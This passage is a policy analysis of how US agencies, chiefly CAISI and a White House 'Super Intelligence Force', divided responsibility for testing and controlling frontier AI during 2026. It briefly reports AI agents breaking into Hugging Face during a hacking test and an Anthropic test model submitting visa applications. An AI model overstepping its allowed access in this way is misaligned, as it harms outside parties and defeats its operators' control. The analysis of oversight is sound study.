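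President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (part of Homeland Security) 60 days to develop classified tests of models' capabilities in cyber operations. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) does not list Commerce among these agencies, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* includes it among the departments with some part in the process.

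About a week later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted model testing to give more weight to security. According to the Wall Street Journal, other officials were upset at Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, whoever ran it.

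Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have been willing to share control of the unit. Around April he invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, to manage it jointly, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a CNA report based on The Information's coverage. The official may have wanted the White House's growing control to look like Lutnick's idea. If the account is accurate, it is evidence against the view that agencies instinctively guard their turf.

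CAISI also had little influence on decisions about particular models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

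On 29 September, Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two weeks later, CNA carried a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* made the informal reporting arrangement public, relying on two unnamed former officials.

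### What the publishing ban did to CAISI

CAISI needed publicity even more than Gifford Pinchot's Forest Service had, because it could neither make developers cooperate nor block a release. Outsiders could judge its skill mainly through the tests it published. After June it kept testing models for the government, but researchers, journalists and most legislators could no longer see the results.

People can easily mistake this kind of silence for a lack of ability. Transformer points out that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Readers of those documents cannot tell whether CAISI found fewer weaknesses because it is much smaller, or found some that neither it nor the companies made public.

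The ban also leaves CAISI open to blame but unable to earn credit outside government. The public will not hear about it when CAISI tests a model well, but if a model it tested causes a disaster, investigators will ask what CAISI missed.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But that is a better reason to withhold parts of a report than to withhold every assessment. Officials also linked the halt to carrying out the June order, whose 60-day deadline passed at the start of August. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and the reports had not resumed by November.

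The instruction to stop publishing came from outside CAISI, so its silence after June is almost no evidence of what its own officials wanted.

### Why the British institute had more influence

UK AISI cannot regulate companies either, but it has more money and staff. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and Associated Press at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because the two outlets count CAISI's funding differently. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

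The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. It also contributes to British regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its published results let outsiders see some of what it can do.

Personal connections also help the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Some people cited by the Associated Press think closeness to the president could similarly bring CAISSI more prominence and money. But the British institute continued to publish as it gained access to the country's leaders. CAISSI's officials are moving closer to the White House while the public can't see their work, so outsiders will find it harder to know whether politics has affected the findings.

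We can't tell from two countries how much of UK AISI's influence comes from its reputation. A larger budget pays for better tests, which improve the institute's reputation, but ministers may also listen to it simply because they decided to fund it generously.

### Prediction 1: who claimed loss of control?

Agencies were expected to claim the dangers closest to their existing work and to leave loss of control alone. Several agencies soon took on cybersecurity. Besides the new tests, the June order assigned Homeland Security to work on defending civilian government computers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Energy Department's main role is in the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes as a programme to use AI for scientific research.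 Such research is familiar work for the department's national laboratories and has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The harm was limited, but the attack was a public example of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions.

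No established agency is known to have responded by claiming authority to prevent loss of control. The White House turned first to AI companies, and on 29 September six of them signed a one-page voluntary accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors, and prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.

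On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of them runs CAISSI or the Commerce Department. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), so its report to the president is due in mid-February 2027.

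At its first meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest any federal body came to claiming responsibility for loss of control, though requesting a study falls far short of accepting that responsibility.

The Force's leaders seem to place that responsibility on the companies. They told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules). The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence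 Force'* (Hindustan Times). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so the Force is willing to deal with models that misbehave, at least afterwards.

This division of work had not changed by the end of the year. On 3 December the Force's members met companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. The companies will operate these controls themselves, including some meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, which is part of the loss-of-control problem.

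Law enforcement agencies chose AI problems that resemble their usual work. The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, will pursue foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Those targets are people who misuse AI, whereas in a loss of control the problem is the AI system itself. The FTC, which protects consumers, went somewhat further. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation can examine how a company handled its models, but it does not make the FTC responsible for keeping them under control.

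The boldest proposal came from a developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. OpenAI has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want shared standards, since it says that pausing some of its own work in September was costly. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

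The first prediction has held so far, but reputation may not be the cause. Trump opposes new regulation, and an agency head who publicly claimed authority over the most capable models would have contradicted him. The evidence is also weaker for biological risk than for cybersecurity. The tests in the June order cover only cyber abilities, and the Force passed biosecurity to the science advisers to cover in their report, so the known competition for familiar work was mostly over cybersecurity.

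### Prediction 2: testing came before responsibility

The American government agreed to test models without accepting responsibility for what they do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Participating developers are to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release. The Force added a study and a system for reporting incidents, and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

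UK AISI fits the prediction too, though less informatively, because its role was already settled before 2026.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable are a partial exception. The government blocked both models, but the tests apparently had little to do with its decision. Commerce used its existing power over exports and did not ask for a lasting duty to decide which models were safe. A government can therefore stop a model without any agency accepting responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

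This is the best supported of the six predictions. The main reservation is that the president and his aides decided most of what agencies would do, so the pattern may reflect their dislike of regulation more than officials' concern for their agencies' reputations.

### Prediction 3: did claims follow incidents and rivals?

The major announcements came after alarming events. Before the June order, Mythos and similar models, which can carry out cyberattacks, had disrupted the administration's hands-off policy. The accord and the Force came after the Hugging Face breach and, as the Associated Press notes, after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI.

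The timing is weaker evidence of a response to the breach than it first appears. Trump announced the Force about twelve weeks after the breach, and other incidents had occurred by then, so almost any announcement in the autumn would have followed one. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation.

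The congressional elections on 3 November may also explain the October task force. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes AI as a volatile campaign issue, with widespread fear about lost jobs and loss of control. An administration that wanted to reassure voters would have had good reason to create a task force then, regardless of what happened in July.

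The evidence on rivalry between agencies is mixed. The Justice Department announced its unit a month after Clayton's appointment and said it would be a leader in protecting against malicious users of AI. The department may have wanted to establish itself in the field before other agencies did. But Attorney General Todd Blanche presented the unit as a partner of Clayton's Force, and he may only have been following the president's lead, much as the FDA's acting commissioner may have followed his superior on cloning. CAISI had the most obvious rival in June but made no public claim, perhaps because the White House had told it to stop speaking.

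Without an independent list of incidents and rivals' moves, the events of 2026 are consistent with the prediction but do little to confirm it.

### Prediction 4: did strong agencies hold back?

The prediction was that agencies with strong reputations would be more cautious than new ones. The NSA and the Treasury have far more reputation to lose than CAISI, yet they took leading roles in testing. Bessent had pushed for a change in that direction. This looks like evidence against the prediction.

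This evidence is weaker than it looks. The order assigned the work to the NSA, and nothing public shows whether the agency wanted it. Bessent may have thought people would blame the Treasury anyway if an AI-assisted attack shut down the banks. The prediction makes an exception for such cases, but nobody had measured beforehand whom the public would blame.

Secrecy also reduces the risk to the NSA's reputation. Most people will never see its tests, and even companies may not know exactly how it decides which models meet the classified threshold. A weak test could go unnoticed until something went wrong. The fourth prediction depends on people being able to watch the agency, and they mostly can't watch the NSA.

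### Prediction 5: did reluctant agencies emphasize procedure?

In its first months, the Force wrote a charter, formed a working group on the accord, planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, and set a series of deadlines for companies. It did not limit how much risk a model may pose. Clayton told reporters that he expected ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and cited the risk management used by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve.

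An unwilling agency might hold meetings and draw up plans, but so would a willing one in its first weeks. There is no sign that Clayton was unwilling, and he described the first meeting on television as "very good". Congress also did not make any agency responsible for preventing a catastrophe over that agency's objections, so the fifth prediction could not be tested in 2026.

### Prediction 6: did blame end anyone's avoidance?

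The White House changed course as public alarm grew. In May Trump refused to sign an order on model testing, but by October his task force was demanding that companies report incidents. However, the prediction is about agencies, and a president is an elected politician whose opponents were campaigning on the issue. He also still held that the government should not regulate AI more heavily.

Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that the change meant much. Lori Trahan criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorization, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or was a public relations exercise. It is not yet clear which it will be, since the Force commissions a report and relies on auditors hired by the companies.

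CAISI's experience suggests that the prediction is missing a condition, because blame can end an agency's avoidance only if the agency is free to act. Legislators began asking about CAISI's missing reports in August, and nothing changed. CAISI's officials could not have answered their critics by publishing without the White House's permission.

### Did CAISI stay away, or did the White House push it aside?

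Reputation theory is mainly about what agencies choose, and CAISI had few choices in 2026. Its budget was small, no law obliged companies or other agencies to listen to it, and the White House had forbidden it to publish. An agency under these limits can appear to be avoiding a task, but CAISI kept testing models throughout. On this evidence, the White House sidelined CAISI, and CAISI did not choose to avoid the work.

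Among the people who took over its role, Cairncross, Kratsios and Wiles work directly for the president, and Sacks was an informal adviser with access to him. Their influence depends far more on his confidence than on what a wide network of audiences believes about them. Cairncross also leads an office with its own role to protect, so he may have had the usual bureaucratic reasons to limit the role of a similar body. The public record isn't enough to distinguish that motive from a sincere belief that security officials would do the work better.

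Responsibility shifted after Mythos alarmed the president's advisers, while developers still thought well of CAISI. A fall in CAISI's reputation is therefore unlikely to have caused the shift, and the principal-agent account explains the contest more simply.

Carpenter's theory can explain CAISI's weakness, but only in retrospect. CAISI arguably lacked both uniqueness and broad support. Security officials could argue that the NSA was a substitute for it, and its best-known defenders were the companies it tested, whose support may have made others doubt its independence. Unlike Pinchot's and Wiley's campaigns in Congress, the contest over AI testing took place inside the executive branch and depended on one person's decisions. Much of it also involved defence and intelligence agencies, which Carpenter left out of his history.

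### Would a law or a new department help?

Two proposals in Congress would give CAISI a firmer position. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June. The new funding would be a third more than the $15 million that Transformer counts for 2026, but about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better".

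The more ambitious Great American AI Act, drafted by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would authorize $100 million and move CAISI out of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while keeping it in Commerce. CAISI would license independent organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Most Democrats found the bill's provision overriding state laws too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

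A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because a president could still replace the director and choose whose advice to follow. Congress could address the publishing ban more directly by requiring CAISI to release its assessments by a fixed date, except for details that would help attackers. This would protect CAISI's technical reputation better than a modest funding increase.

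Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, while a safety unit may have to delay profitable products. The candidates are Energy, State and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. Energy's reputation seems the best match, because it has technical laboratories, does national security work and already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. At the Pentagon, CAISI's work would probably become even more secret, and foreign governments would have more reason to doubt its findings.

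Moving CAISI to another department would carry risks, as FEMA's troubles after it joined Homeland Security suggest, and CAISI has few staff to spare. A good host would also have to want the unit. Legislators made the relocation proposals that Transformer describes, and none of the three departments is known to have asked for CAISI.

Mingyan Liu's proposals for the Federation of American Scientists would not reorganize the agencies. Federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, would check the NSA's work. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing which partners get early access to new models. Security officials would still make the final decision. The proposals would help CAISSI less than a large new budget would, but they would give NIST, its parent body, a visible public task and let people outside the NSA catch mistakes.

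The next Congress may be more receptive. Engadget reports that Democrats won majorities in November, and Trahan has already objected to leaving AI policy to a task force that has no basis in law. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

### The predictions and the record to early December 2026

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
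|---|---|---|
| 1. Agencies claim familiar dangers and leave loss of control alone | Security agencies took on cyber risks. The Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of model control but left prevention to companies | Held so far, although the president assigned much of the work |
| 2. Testing and advice come before responsibility | The June order set up tests and disclaimed any licensing power. UK AISI still had no regulatory power | Best supported, with the export controls on two models as a partial exception |
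| 3. Claims cluster after incidents and rivals' moves | New bodies appeared after serious incidents, but also around an election | Consistent but unproven |
| 4. Agencies with strong reputations hold back more than new ones | The NSA and the Treasury took leading parts in testing. Nobody had measured whom the public would blame | Undecided, with some evidence against it |
| 5. A reluctant agency stresses procedure over results | The Force stressed procedure, but no agency received the task against its known wishes | Untested |
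| 6. Avoidance ends once inaction draws the blame | The White House changed course amid public alarm. CAISI could not publish when Congress asked about its reports | Not shown for any agency |
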